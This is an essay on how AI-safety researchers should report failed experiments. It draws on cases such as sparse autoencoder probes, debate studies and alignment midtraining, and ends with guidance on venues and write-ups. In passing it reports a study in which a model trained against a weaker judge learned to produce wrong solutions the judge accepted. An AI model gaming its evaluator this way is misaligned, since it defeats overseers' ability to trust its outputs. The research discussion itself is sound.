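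However, discovery needs its own tests, and a February 2026 comparison casts doubt on the standard ones. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared normal autoencoders with handicapped versions, in which part of the network stayed at or near its random starting values. If a handicapped version scores as well as a normal one, the score is not evidence that the normal one has learned meaningful concepts. The handicapped versions came close to the normal ones on how easily a language model could describe the latents (0.87 against 0.90) and on probing (0.69 against 0.72), and matched them at making targeted edits to a model's answers (0.73 against 0.72).

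The best of these baselines was only mildly restricted, since each latent's direction could rotate by up to about 37 degrees from its random start. Versions with fully frozen parts often did clearly worse. With one common design, a normal autoencoder explained 85% of the variation in the activations, while the fully frozen versions explained about 60%. On probing, though, even an autoencoder with a fully frozen decoder could do as well as a normal one. With tens of thousands of latents, some will match almost any concept by chance.

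Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features so that, unlike with real activations, they knew the correct answer. In the more realistic version, three of four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features while accounting for 71% of the variation. The fourth recovered 43%. They present these results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not as a verdict on the method. This criticism does little to weaken the trainees' negative result, because the trainees had compared latents with ordinary probes and had not treated a good score as proof.

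Other work has tried to fix the problem. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) hypothesises that autoencoders generalise poorly because their encoder estimates the latents in a single step. In a toy example, finding the best sparse explanation separately for each input recovered the hidden variables when an autoencoder did not. If that holds in language models, splitting activations into a few concepts may still be a sound idea, even though autoencoders do it poorly. Malandri, Mercorio and Serino (2026), in *ProbeSAE*, instead adjust existing autoencoders using labelled examples of the target concept, to narrow the gap with ordinary probes. This gives up some of the advantage of learning without labels.

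The trainees' study is now also a benchmark for such repairs, and a Python package, *sae probes*, lets anyone run it on a new autoencoder. *Shaped SAEs* (October 2026) introduced a design that beat the available alternatives on another set of tests at both layers examined, but improved only marginally on the trainees' 113 datasets.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies from the same month, suggests that researchers still disagree mainly because they are comparing different things. It describes one test of controlling which language a model answers in, where a simple difference between average activations scored 84.5 and the equivalent method with latents scored 42.3. But the two methods worked on different layers, so the autoencoder may not explain the whole gap. The survey also covers a system that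 uses latents to remove information about language, so that a search engine can match documents by meaning across languages.

*Rakuten SAE Probes for PII Detection*, from the company Goodfire, describes training both latent probes and ordinary probes to detect personal data, then choosing the best performers for deployment, which is roughly what the trainees' hypothetical practitioner does. The trainees' negative result is an average over many tasks, so it does not rule out latent probes doing better on a particular one.

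### Whether a trainee could have done this alone

In autumn 2023, another MATS trainee had asked almost the same question. *Classifying representations of sparse autoencoders* reports that probes on latents did worse than ordinary probes at telling positive film reviews from negative ones. The trainee used one dataset and two small models, called the results negative, and dropped plans to try latents for steering.

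A commenter reran the code and found that the autoencoder for one early layer had only two active latents across the whole dataset, so the probe had only two numbers from which to classify film reviews. The experiment was close to broken for at least that layer, and the rest was too narrow to support much of a conclusion about autoencoders in general. The post's conclusion happened to agree with the later study, but a reader in 2023 had little reason to rely on it. When Kantamneni and Engels reviewed earlier work in 2025, they knew of only two negative results on practical tasks, and this post was not one of them.

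The 2023 trainee also had a well-known mentor, Dan Hendrycks, so mentorship alone does not explain the difference. The later study was informative largely because its design addressed the obvious alternative explanations for a negative result. It used 113 datasets, so it was hard to blame an unlucky choice of task, and it tested a second model, which made it less likely that one set of autoencoders was at fault. Some latents detected certain concepts almost perfectly, a partial positive control showing that the code could find a useful latent where one existed. The result also contradicted what many researchers, including the trainees, had expected.

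Little of this required unusual resources. The autoencoders were already public, and training a probe takes far less computing than training a language model. Engels devised the quiver of arrows, and Kantamneni prepared most of the datasets and ran the baselines. But both worked at MIT, and Engels had already co-written research on autoencoders, so neither was a typical beginner. Their mentors supplied the question and at least one decisive check. A less experienced trainee could probably have run the same comparisons on 20 datasets, but might not have thought to test an ordinary probe on unrelated text. Without that test, the trainee would have stopped with an exciting claim about what only latents can do.

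Good mentors did not prevent a premature conclusion either, since the trainees had the same supervision when they publicly recommended the method after two weeks. They reversed the recommendation because they kept working on the project for months. Trainees who move on after each short sprint do not spend that long on a project. DeepMind's experiment would have been harder still for a trainee to reproduce, because the team retrained its autoencoders to find out whether poor training data explained the failure. A trainee who could not retrain them would have had to report that those particular autoencoders failed, without saying whether the training data was the cause.

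## When is a failed attempt mistaken for a refutation?

Readers can easily misremember a finding that certain autoencoders did worse than ordinary probes as proof that autoencoders are useless. A finding usually loses its conditions gradually, even when everyone who repeats it is honest. The researcher shortens it to fit a title, and people who have read only the title repeat it. Newcomers then hear from someone they trust that others tried the idea and it didn't work, but nobody can tell them whether the original test used 100 prompts or 10,000.

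Research on AI debate can help check how often this happens, because two null results with blunt titles appeared in 2022 and positive results followed. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two equally capable systems argue for different answers to a question, and a human or a weaker model decides which is right. The method relies on the assumption that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

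### Two null results on debate

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used questions about texts of roughly 5,000 words, mostly science fiction stories. Hired writers argued for either the correct answer or a tempting wrong one in up to 500 characters and picked one to three short supporting quotations. Then 194 online workers chose between the two answers, with 90 seconds to look at the story. Depending on the round, they saw the story alone, the story with the quotations, or the story with both the quotations and the arguments. They did worst with the story alone and best with the quotations but no arguments.

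Parrish and colleagues wrote that the result might be specific to their set-up and was "not strong evidence against the broad potential usefulness" of debate. They suspected that debaters might need to answer each other's arguments. Their title mentions the single turn and the type of question but leaves out the 90 seconds.

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments to the group's earlier experiment. Its 16 judges, chosen for their performance in a pilot, had up to five minutes per judgment. They answered 74.8% of questions correctly when they saw only quotations, and 72.2% when they also saw arguments and counter-arguments. When the researchers gave them a stronger incentive to abstain if unsure, the figures were 66.7% and 64.7%. Neither the arguments nor the incentive significantly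 affected how often judges were right when they did answer.

The abstracts of the two papers show that the researchers dropped the conditions from their own finding within six months. In the first, they "do not find" that explanations in their set-up improve accuracy. In the second, they write that previous research "has shown" that a single turn of arguments in this format is not helpful, and they conclude that for reading comprehension questions "debate is not a helpful format", without mentioning the time limit or the number of turns.

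The forum announcement of the first study, *A Small Negative Result on Debate* (Bowman, 2022), was more careful. Bowman called the result "a very slight update" towards debate being difficult to use in practice, and added that readers probably shouldn't change their view of debate unless they were interested in that exact application. Christiano replied that it was a shame people don't normally publish early-stage and negative results, and strongly suspected that longer debates could handle these questions. After the second null result, Bowman wrote that the group was still broadly optimistic about debate, though not on this task with so little time and discussion.

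### Why later debates helped

A later study from the same university group, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), used the same collection of questions and found that debate helped. The researchers recruited 19 people to debate and judge, 12 of them undergraduates on New York University's debate team. Judges saw only the short extracts from the story that debaters quoted. They could question the debaters and prolong the debate for a small penalty. The researchers compared this with "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04).

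Michael and colleagues suggested three reasons why their result differed from the earlier ones: debaters had to expect further criticism until the judge was convinced, judges could ask questions, and judges could not skim the story. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters, hid the story from the judges, and fixed the debates at three rounds. Human accuracy was 88% with debate, 78% with consultancy, and 60% with only the question and the answers. Judges who could ask questions did no better than judges who could not. Since debate helped without questions or an open-ended length, the hidden story is probably the main difference.

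However, the later studies also compared debate with a different baseline. The 2022 judges did about as well without arguments because they had a glimpse of the story and well-chosen quotations, while the people who scored 60% had neither. The closest 2022 comparison is between workers who saw only the story and workers who also saw quotations and arguments, and the second group did better there too. The later studies show that hearing both sides is better than hearing one unreliable expert. They did not test whether arguments help someone who can already skim the text and see the best quotations, so the original null results may still be correct.

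Michael and colleagues also got a null result when GPT-4 was the debater, with accuracy of 78% for debate and 80% for consultancy. They thought the model might be too weak at arguing, and found that 35% of the material it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for human debaters. Three months later, Khan and colleagues got their positive result with a newer version of GPT-4, choosing the most persuasive of 16 candidate arguments each time. Michael and colleagues' positive result with human debaters could easily have been null too. If the true difference is 10 points, an identical repeat would have slightly less than a 50% chance of reaching significance.

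### Whether the null results deterred anyone

There is no sign that the 2022 results discouraged the people most closely involved. Sam Bowman co-wrote all four papers, and pilots for the 2023 study began in autumn 2022, around the time the second null result appeared. Newcomers took up the idea too. Khan and colleagues' paper had three lead authors, two of whom had MATS funding for part of the project.

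But these newcomers worked with Bowman and with Ethan Perez, who had also co-written the first null result, so they could learn exactly what had failed. We would have no record of a student elsewhere who read only the title and chose another topic. The case is therefore reassuring about researchers with inside knowledge of an experiment, but much weaker evidence about outsiders.

Later papers have cited the null results fairly accurately. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) gives the dataset, the number of rounds and some of the reasons Michael and colleagues offered for the different outcome. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) also gives the dataset and the number of turns, but it doesn't mention the judges' access to the story, which is probably the condition that mattered most.

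Positive results can also be reported without the conditions they were obtained under. Khan and colleagues' title doesn't mention that the judges could not read the story. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) calls debate the leading method of its kind but objects that most of the positive findings come from experiments that deny the judge access to reference material.

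Recent experiments have dropped that restriction. Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, trained a model on mathematics problems and used a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. When the model worked alone, it learned to produce wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% before falling. When a second copy of the model criticised each solution, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near its peak for much longer. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%. The researchers had to limit each criticism to at most 150 words because the critic otherwise won almost every time by writing at length.

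Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested people on unfamiliar topics in science and technology. They chose questions so that about half the participants would start with the wrong general belief. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single expert did not help. The improvement is large, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall was not significant.

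Researchers are therefore still studying debate in late 2026, but it has not yet been shown to work in practice. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using this kind of oversight in production.

### OpenAI's test of alignment midtraining

A more recent null result concerns the idea that AI systems behave badly partly because they were trained on so much text about AI behaving badly. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on varying amounts of text about AI. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced a misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later stages of training weakened the effect but did not remove it.

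OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested the idea on a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The researchers added the documents in a "midtraining" stage, after the initial training on general text and before the training in reasoning. They trained one copy of the model on 230,000 documents about AI choosing well, a second on 230,000 about AI choosing badly, and a third on neither set.

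On Tice and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, the three copies ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller than in the original study. On most tests of ordinary chat, the first two copies scored similarly, and both did at least as well as the third. On tests in which the model acted as an agent, for example by writing code, all three had similar average scores.

The multiple-choice questions worked much like a positive control, because they showed that the documents had changed the model. OpenAI also kept the claim narrow. The title is a question, and the researchers describe "early negative results" for one model and one variety of midtraining. They note that 340 million tokens may have been too few and that adding the documents earlier might work better, and they remained excited about other varieties of midtraining. Before publishing, they discussed the work with Kyle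 O'Brien, who co-wrote the original paper.

The original team responded publicly and mostly agreed. They saw promising signs in the chat tests and some of the agent tests, and said they had built the dataset in about three days to answer a narrow question. They accepted that in most settings documents about bad AI had helped as much as documents about good AI. They think the documents mainly make ideas about alignment more prominent to the model, rather than giving it a character to imitate. OpenAI had suggested a similar explanation. The result therefore counts more against the original theory, that models come to behave as well or as badly as the AIs described in their training documents, than against midtraining as a technique.

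Other researchers kept working on the technique. In May 2026, Anthropic proposed midtraining on documents that explain the principles a model should follow. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (September 2026) confirms that midtraining can change how a model generalises from later examples. It also reports that the effect is much weaker when the later training uses reinforcement learning, as OpenAI's did, and concludes that midtraining is not a comprehensive fix. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a variant that limited the spread of bad behaviour under reinforcement learning, although three versions with different document content failed.

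OpenAI's null result seems to have narrowed the question without settling it. But OpenAI is well known and has an informed audience, and the original authors had good reason to reply. A trainee who posts a failed test of someone else's idea may get no reply, and then nobody corrects readers who conclude too much from the failure.

### When sharing results makes a group less reliable

Philosophers of science have used computer models to study whether a community can overreact to early failures. Zollman (2007), in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, simulated scientists choosing between a familiar method and a new one that is slightly better. Each scientist uses whichever method looks better so far, based on their own results and those of connected colleagues. A scientist who gives up on the new method produces no more data about it. If the first results are unlucky and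 everyone sees them, everyone may give up and never discover the mistake. If fewer scientists are connected, some never see the bad results and continue testing. Zollman found that less communication can make a community more reliable, but also slower to reach an answer.

In the invented deception experiment, sharing results is harmful only when it stops people from collecting more data. Suppose the training method works and four teams each plan a test with 50% power. If they work independently, the chance that all four miss the effect is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If the first team posts its result and the others give up whenever it is null, the chance that the community misses the effect is 50%. If all four teams finish and then pool their data, they have 400 prompts per model, and the chance of missing it is about 2%.

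Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016, *In Epistemic Networks, is Less Really More?*) reran such models with other settings and found that the benefit of less communication is not robust. It appears mainly on hard problems, with few scientists, small samples and two almost equally good methods. They argue that only robust results should guide real communities, and call reducing communication "a robustly poor recommendation".

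Trainees' experiments resemble the hard cases in that only a few people may work on an idea, often with small samples. But the simulated scientists receive each other's data and weigh it correctly. Someone who hears only that an idea "didn't work" has no data to weigh, and could give up sooner than the simulated scientists would. Trainees therefore have little reason, based on these models, to withhold their results, but some reason to include the counts.

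### When readers dismiss a null result

The opposite mistake is to ignore a null result that deserves attention. Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2024), in *The Null Result Penalty*, asked economists to evaluate descriptions of studies that differed in whether the result was null. The economists considered the studies with null results less publishable, less important and lower in quality, even when the sample size and precision were the same. They also wrongly thought the null results were less precisely estimated. The penalty was about as large among journal editors as among PhD students, so experience doesn't seem to reduce it.

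The penalty was larger when experts had predicted a large effect, which is when a sound null result should change people's minds the most. An earlier version of the paper, *The Null Result Penalty* (2022), reports that the penalty was also larger when the description gave p-values rather than standard errors.

A reader might think a trainee's experiment was poor and still come away with a vague sense that the idea it tested fails. But a reader who underestimates a study's precision will usually give its result too little weight.

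People are probably more likely to ignore most trainees' posts than to mistake them for refutations. Few people may read them, and those who do have little reason to trust a beginner's code. For example, the 2023 MATS post on autoencoders and film reviews seems to have had little influence.

Readers are more likely to take a post as a refutation when it is the only public attempt at an idea. A trainee with a dozen possible projects loses little by crossing one off, and may do so after reading only a title. A mentor who half remembers the post can lead several trainees to drop the idea. This error may be rarer than ignoring a sound negative result, which wastes one attempt, but it can do more damage because a group that abandons a good idea loses everything the idea would have produced.

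### The break-even point

The two errors can be compared by completing the earlier sum, in which an illustrative post about a certain dead end avoided 80 hours of repeated work and took 20 hours to write and read. If the trainee's null result leaves a 14% chance that the idea works, the expected saving is smaller:

0.86 × 80 − 20 = 48.8 hours

Suppose that a working idea is worth 2,000 hours of research time, after subtracting the work needed to develop it. If the post were certain to make everyone drop a working idea, the expected loss would be:

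0.14 × 2,000 = 280 hours

The post saves time on average if the chance that it leads someone to drop a working idea is below 48.8/280, or about 17%.

In the calculation, four other teams would try the idea, and each had a 25% chance of finding and heeding the post. The chance of losing a working idea is lower than that, because another team may still succeed. If each team's test has 50% power, the chance that at least one of the four detects a working idea without the post is 1 − 0.5⁴, or 94%. With the post, each team has a 75% chance of going ahead and so a 37.5% chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 1 − 0.625⁴, or 85%. The post therefore raises the chance of losing a working idea by about 9 percentage points, which is below the threshold, and saves about 24 hours overall.

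This assumes that the teams decide separately. Suppose instead there is a 25% chance that the idea gets a bad reputation and all four teams drop it, and a 75% chance that none do. The average number of teams put off is the same, but the chance of losing a working idea rises by 0.25 × 94%, or about 23 percentage points. The post now causes a net loss of about 17 hours. If a few readers independently take a failure too seriously, the harm is limited because others continue, but a shared belief that the idea doesn't work can do enough harm to outweigh all the time saved.

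The threshold also depends heavily on the other inputs. The table changes one at a time.

| Input | Original value | New value | Break-even chance of losing a working idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a working idea | 2,000 hours | 500 hours | 70% |
| Value of a working idea | 2,000 hours | 10,000 hours | 3% |
| Chance that the idea works despite the null result | 14% | 3% | 96% |
| Chance that the idea works despite the null result | 14% | 20% | 11% |
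| Hours per attempt | 80 | 240 | 67% |
| Hours per attempt | 80 | 16 | None: the post loses time anyway |
| Hours of writing | 10 | 1 | 21% |

The value of a working idea is the hardest input to estimate. Most ideas that trainees test are small variations on existing methods, and 500 hours might be too high an estimate for many of them. A few could be worth far more than 10,000 hours, and for those, even a small chance of deterring everyone from trying them again would matter more than the repeated work.

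A trainee has more control over the chance that the idea still works despite the null result. A null result from 400 prompts per model, with a positive control that rules out most bugs, lowers that chance to about 3%. Posting is then almost certain to save time, even if every reader treats the result as final. If the chance stays at 20%, as it does when the script loads the same model twice, readers have learned nothing about the idea, and anyone who drops it because of the post has made a mistake.

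## How and where should a failed experiment be reported?

Readers are less likely to drop a good idea by mistake if they can tell from the write-up what kind of failure occurred. Most of the information they need fits on one page, and a trainee can collect nearly all of it during the project.

### What readers need

A write-up should state the exact claim that the experiment tested, including the model, the data, the measure and any setting that might matter, because people who repeat the finding can't restore a condition that was left out. It helps to write the claim down early. Before writing any measurement code, the researcher behind the withdrawn activation-copying experiment now notes what number to expect if the idea is right and what number to expect if it is wrong. If the two are the same, there is no point in running the test. They were the same in one of the researcher's earlier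 tests, which added a pattern to a model's activations and then measured how much of the pattern was there. The almost perfect straight line in the results therefore came from arithmetic and not from the model.

Readers also need to know the smallest effect the test could reliably have found, which was about 13 percentage points in the invented trainee example. Without it, they can't tell an inconclusive result from a negative one. The raw counts let others combine the result with later tests. The write-up should also state whether a positive control passed. If the trainee didn't run one, the write-up should mention that so readers can allow for a higher chance of a bug.

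The author should say how many settings they tried for the new method and how many for the baseline, since a method can lose just because it was tuned less. In another comparison, the activation-copying author did eight rounds of searching for a good baseline setting but tried only one setting, worked out by hand, for their own method. Readers should also be able to compare the baseline's score with published figures. Lossfunk's *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, an account of four attempts at automated research, describes one project in which an AI system went on to test its hypothesis even though its baseline scored 95% below established benchmarks, which made any comparison with that baseline meaningless.

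The hours spent on a failed experiment show how hard the author tried. "I couldn't get it to work" is stronger evidence after 200 hours than after ten, and the figure helps anyone planning another attempt decide how much time to set aside.

Karl and colleagues consider open, readable code even more important for negative results than for positive ones. Other researchers may want to build on the attempt, and if the result is surprising, they will want to rule out a faulty implementation. For an experiment like the trainee's, the models' full answers may be as useful as the code, because a reader could notice in ten minutes that the scoring software had marked evasive answers as honest. The author should also check that strangers can open the links. BorisTheBrave evidently did not do this for one of the projects in *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)*.

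Readers will want to know why the experiment failed so they can judge whether a different version might work. Karl and colleagues would ideally like an in-depth analysis. Authors who can't provide one should offer an intuition and some questions that might lead to an explanation. If they can't do that either, they should at least say whether the cause is worth looking for, which a trainee can nearly always do. Authors should also separate the causes they tested from those they only suspect, because other people can easily repeat a guess as if it were a finding.

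Finally, the author should say what they would try next, or that they would drop the idea. A suggested next step gives another team a place to start, and either answer helps show whether the author doubts the whole idea or only this version of it.

### Rewriting the invented example

Suppose the trainee's draft has the title "Method X does not reduce deception" and a one-sentence summary: "We found no significant difference between method X and standard training, so the method does not work." A version that claims only what the experiment showed might look like this:

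> **100 prompts were too few to tell whether method X halves deception**
>
> I trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter chat model with method X and another with standard training, and tested each on 100 prompts that invite deception. The standard model gave 20 deceptive answers and the method X model gave 16. The 95% confidence interval runs from a rise of 7 percentage points to a fall of 15, so method X might more than halve deception, do nothing, or make it slightly worse. I could reliably have detected only a drop of 13 points or more. I trained each model once with default settings and did not run a positive control, so a bug could also explain the result. The project took 25 hours. The code and all 200 answers are public. I suspect the training was too weak, but I have not checked. Next I would train for longer and use at least 200 prompts per model.

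The word "inconclusive" comes first because many people will read only the title. The summary is much longer than the original, but it contains every item readers need, and the trainee could post it as the whole write-up.

The title should depend on the evidence. If the trainee had used 2,000 prompts per model, passed a positive control and found deception rates of 20% and 19.5%, a fair title would be "Method X lowered deception by less than 3 points in a 7-billion-parameter model". If the script had loaded the same model twice, the title should not mention method X. "Check that your evaluation script isn't loading the same model twice" would reach the people who can use the warning, and readers would be unlikely to mistake it for evidence about the method.

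### How much to write

The time spent on a write-up should depend on how much other people can learn from it. The times in this table are rough guesses.

| What happened | Suitable form | Time to write |
|---|---|---|
| The trainee abandoned the project before any test | A comment on a related post, or a line in a shared log | 10 minutes |
| The experiment was broken | A short note about the bug | 30 minutes |
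| The result was inconclusive | A short post, or one entry in a batch | 1 to 2 hours |
| A replication failed | A message to the original authors, then a comment or post | 2 to 10 hours |
| An idea that others are likely to try got a negative result | A full post | About 10 hours |
| A negative result overturned a common belief, and the author can explain why | A paper | Several weeks |

A paper that takes three weeks, or 120 hours, to write has to prevent one and a half 80-hour attempts to save as much time as it took. A one-hour note breaks even on average if it has a 1-in-80 chance of preventing one such attempt. Papers have other benefits, especially for the author's career, but few failed mini-projects would save others enough time to justify a paper on that basis alone.

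Several small failures can share one post. Google DeepMind's interpretability team did this in its 2024 progress update, and BorisTheBrave covered three projects at once. One post takes less of readers' attention than several, and no single result has to seem important enough to stand alone. But someone searching for method X is unlikely to find a post titled "What I tried this spring". A trainee can make the results easier to find by giving each experiment its own heading that names the method and the model. They can also leave a short comment with a link under the post or paper that inspired the experiment, since people about to try an idea may not search for failures but will probably reread the original proposal.

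### Forums, workshops and journals

A forum is the obvious choice for most trainees because it is free and fast, but careful checking is rare there. The Alignment Journal, which MacKinlay and Riedel announced, compared existing venues in its April 2026 plans and noted that only the most popular online work tends to get a thorough expert review. A trainee's null result is unlikely to be that popular, so it makes sense to ask one competent person to read the draft before posting it.

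Workshops are more formal. "I Can't Believe It's Not Better!", a series associated with the machine learning conference NeurIPS, invites unexpected negative results. Karl and colleagues report that its 2023 edition focused on failures of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. They also mention a separate workshop on negative results in language processing. A result that doesn't fit that year's theme may have to wait or go elsewhere. According to the Alignment Journal's comparison, workshops are expensive to attend, filter poorly for quality and do not provide a formal publication. But they offer a deadline and an audience that came to hear about failures, which may matter more to a beginner.

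*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal launched in 2022, reviews papers all year. Its policy is to judge papers by whether the evidence supports their claims and whether some readers would be interested, rather than by how important the work seems. This suits a sound but unexciting negative result. Publication there can also lead to a conference presentation, and NeurIPS (2026) selected 64 TMLR papers for its journal track. The trainee would still have to write a full paper and answer reviewers.

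The most prestigious option is the main track of NeurIPS, which in 2026 began asking authors to choose one of five contribution types, including "Negative Results". NeurIPS now gives reviewers guidance on such papers, as Karl and colleagues had suggested conferences do two years earlier. Under this guidance, authors must support a negative result with deeper analysis, using careful experiments, proofs or both. It is not enough that an experiment turned out differently from what the researchers hoped. The result should also contradict something that many researchers believe and change how they approach an important question. Proving that a straight line cannot separate two groups with a curved boundary between them would be rigorous and important, but it would fail because it would surprise nobody. Authors do not have to offer a solution to the problem they identify.

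NeurIPS's examples of suitable papers are a proof that risk scores cannot satisfy several definitions of fairness at once and a 2016 study showing that the usual explanations for why models perform well on new data do not work for neural networks. Neither paper just reports that a new method failed to beat its baseline. The invented experiment would be rejected immediately, and even the version with 2,000 prompts would probably be rejected unless many researchers had expected method X to work. Kantamneni and Engels's study of sparse autoencoders would have had a better chance, since it was thorough and its result was surprising.

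The process is also slow. NeurIPS allows nine pages of main text, requires a checklist on matters such as reproducibility, and has authors remove identifying information from their paper and code. Full papers were due on 6 May 2026, with decisions promised on 24 September, 20 weeks later. MATS's main phase would be over by then. Authors cannot change the contribution type after submission. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that the main track accepted 5,290 of 21,575 papers (24.5%) that year, before the new type existed. That rate covers papers of every kind, so it is only a loose guide to a negative result's chances.

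### What the Alignment Journal accepts

The journal's organisers at first had no plans for replications and gave low priority to accepting papers before their results were known. One organiser doubted that replications matter as much in machine learning as in the physical sciences, but saw a strong general case for them and left the decision to the future editorial board.

The Alignment Journal's current policy, from September 2026, is more open to failures, though not to most of the ones that trainees produce. The journal says negative results are in scope and that it would like more of them. It lists impossibility proofs, counterexamples to claimed guarantees, refutations of published results, and failed attempts to formalise an idea, if the author can explain why they failed. A replication that clearly overturned a published claim might qualify, although the policy does not mention replications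 by name.

However, a paper's main claim must still be significant if the reader ignores the particular model, dataset or benchmark. The editors decline without review any paper that evaluates a model without a theoretical or conceptual advance, or that presents an unprincipled training technique evaluated mainly by performance. The invented experiment would fail on both counts, however many prompts the trainee used. It might become suitable if the trainee discovered why a whole class of training methods cannot reduce deception and used the experiment as evidence. When the Alignment Journal published the policy, it was inviting selected papers and planned to open submissions to everyone in October.

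Two of the Alignment Journal's rules could help prevent readers from taking a failure for a refutation. Authors must present caveats as prominently as their seriousness deserves, in the abstract if necessary. Each accepted paper also comes with a second abstract, in which a reviewer describes the paper's strengths and weaknesses and says who should read it. The journal tried reviewer abstracts with a conference in 2025, paying reviewers $100 for each one, and had very little conflict with authors. Trainees can copy the idea for free by asking a friend to read the draft and write two sentences on what it shows. If the friend writes "method X doesn't work", the draft needs more editing.

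### Deciding to publish before the results are known

Even a well-chosen venue receives only the results that authors decide to write up. Registered reports are meant to fix this. The researcher submits the question, design and analysis plan. Reviewers assess these, often ask for changes, and can accept the study in principle before data collection begins. The researcher then runs the study and submits the full paper. Reviewers then check whether the researcher followed the plan and whether the data support the conclusions, but they cannot reject the paper for finding no effect.

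The psychologist Christopher Chambers introduced the modern format for registered reports at the journal *Cortex* in 2013, and many journals, including *Nature*, have since adopted it. Anne Scheel and colleagues found in 2021 that about 96% of ordinary psychology articles reported significant results, compared with 44% of the hypotheses in registered reports. Publication bias might not explain the whole gap, because researchers may choose riskier hypotheses for registered reports.

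A trainee on a 12-week programme has little time to wait for a first round of review. Karl and colleagues note that even preregistration without review, in which researchers just publicly record a plan, has not caught on in machine learning, partly, they think, because of the field's pace. They suggest that authors finish the experiments as usual and submit a first version with the results removed, so that reviewers judge the idea and the design before seeing the outcome. This avoids the delay, but reviewers can no longer improve the design, and authors can still choose not to submit a disappointing study.

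Riedel saw a further difficulty for the Alignment Journal. A journal would have to require preregistration to prevent selective reporting, but authors could then take unregistered experiments elsewhere, so journals would need to act together. Riedel also thought preregistration was too cumbersome for exploratory work and made sense mainly for late-stage medical trials and major disputes. That seems right for a trainee's first look at an idea, but it is less convincing for replications or a final test of a method, where the design is mostly settled. In those cases the trainee could post a dated paragraph with the hypothesis, the number of prompts and the smallest drop that would matter. MATS fellows could take the text from their research plans.

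### A registry for alignment experiments

In *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* (2023), Aaron Scher considered a shared database where researchers would register their plans. It would be linked to a venue that deliberately accepted negative and neutral results, ideally with publication guaranteed whatever the outcome. Scher hoped that researchers would choose projects better if they could see what others had tried. Automated researchers might one day read thousands of small studies that no person would have time for.

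Besides doubting the quality of the entries and whether reviewing them was the best use of reviewers' time, Scher saw several practical problems. Many researchers would need to take part, although some work would stay private anyway. Writing up failures might not be worth the effort if nobody respects the venue. Preregistration is also difficult when results could be hazardous. Researchers should not have to publish a dangerous result, but failing to publish a registered study can reveal that they found something. Scher was also unsure how the registry would affect which projects people chose. They might avoid repeating the same bad idea, or they might all copy each other's registered projects.

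Scher decided to favour cheaper measures, such as small grants for write-ups, over the registry, and the history of similar ventures supports that decision. Karl and colleagues describe an online journal for negative results in language processing and machine learning that had seen little activity in recent years, and a special issue on unexpected results that had no successor.

Some of these objections are weaker when AI agents run the experiments. The agents' forum in Chen and colleagues' August 2026 study resembled Scher's registry, and it worked because agents wrote the entries, a machine checked them, and participation was compulsory. None of these conditions holds for a loose community of human trainees.

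*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a platform for "continuous reviewing" that would require less of each contributor. Researchers could post negative results, replications, criticisms and unfinished experiments at any time, and others could comment on them or continue the work. A page might collect everything known about one claim. If someone showed that an assumption was false, the system would flag the claims that depended on it and alert the people following them. Contributors would get public credit for small pieces of work, much as programmers do on code-sharing sites.

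As motivation, Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same behaviour in a neural network. A third paper later found that each was partly right and that differences in method had made them impossible to compare. Filing results under the claim they concern would make failures much easier to find than if they were scattered across forum posts, and readers would see a null result next to the evidence on the other side. But Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the platform depends on active users and has none yet. It would also need a way to handle incompetent experiments, Scher's first worry. Until such a platform exists, a comment under the original paper's forum post at least puts a failed result next to the claim it concerns.

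### What AI writing tools change

A language model can turn a trainee's notes and results into a readable post in minutes, but this saves less time than it may seem to. In the earlier dead-end example, cutting the writing from ten hours to two raises the net saving from 60 hours to 68. If readers distrust the post because it sounds machine-written, and the chance that a team finds and heeds it falls from 25% to 5%, the net saving drops to 4 hours, and if a moderator rejects the post, it saves nothing.

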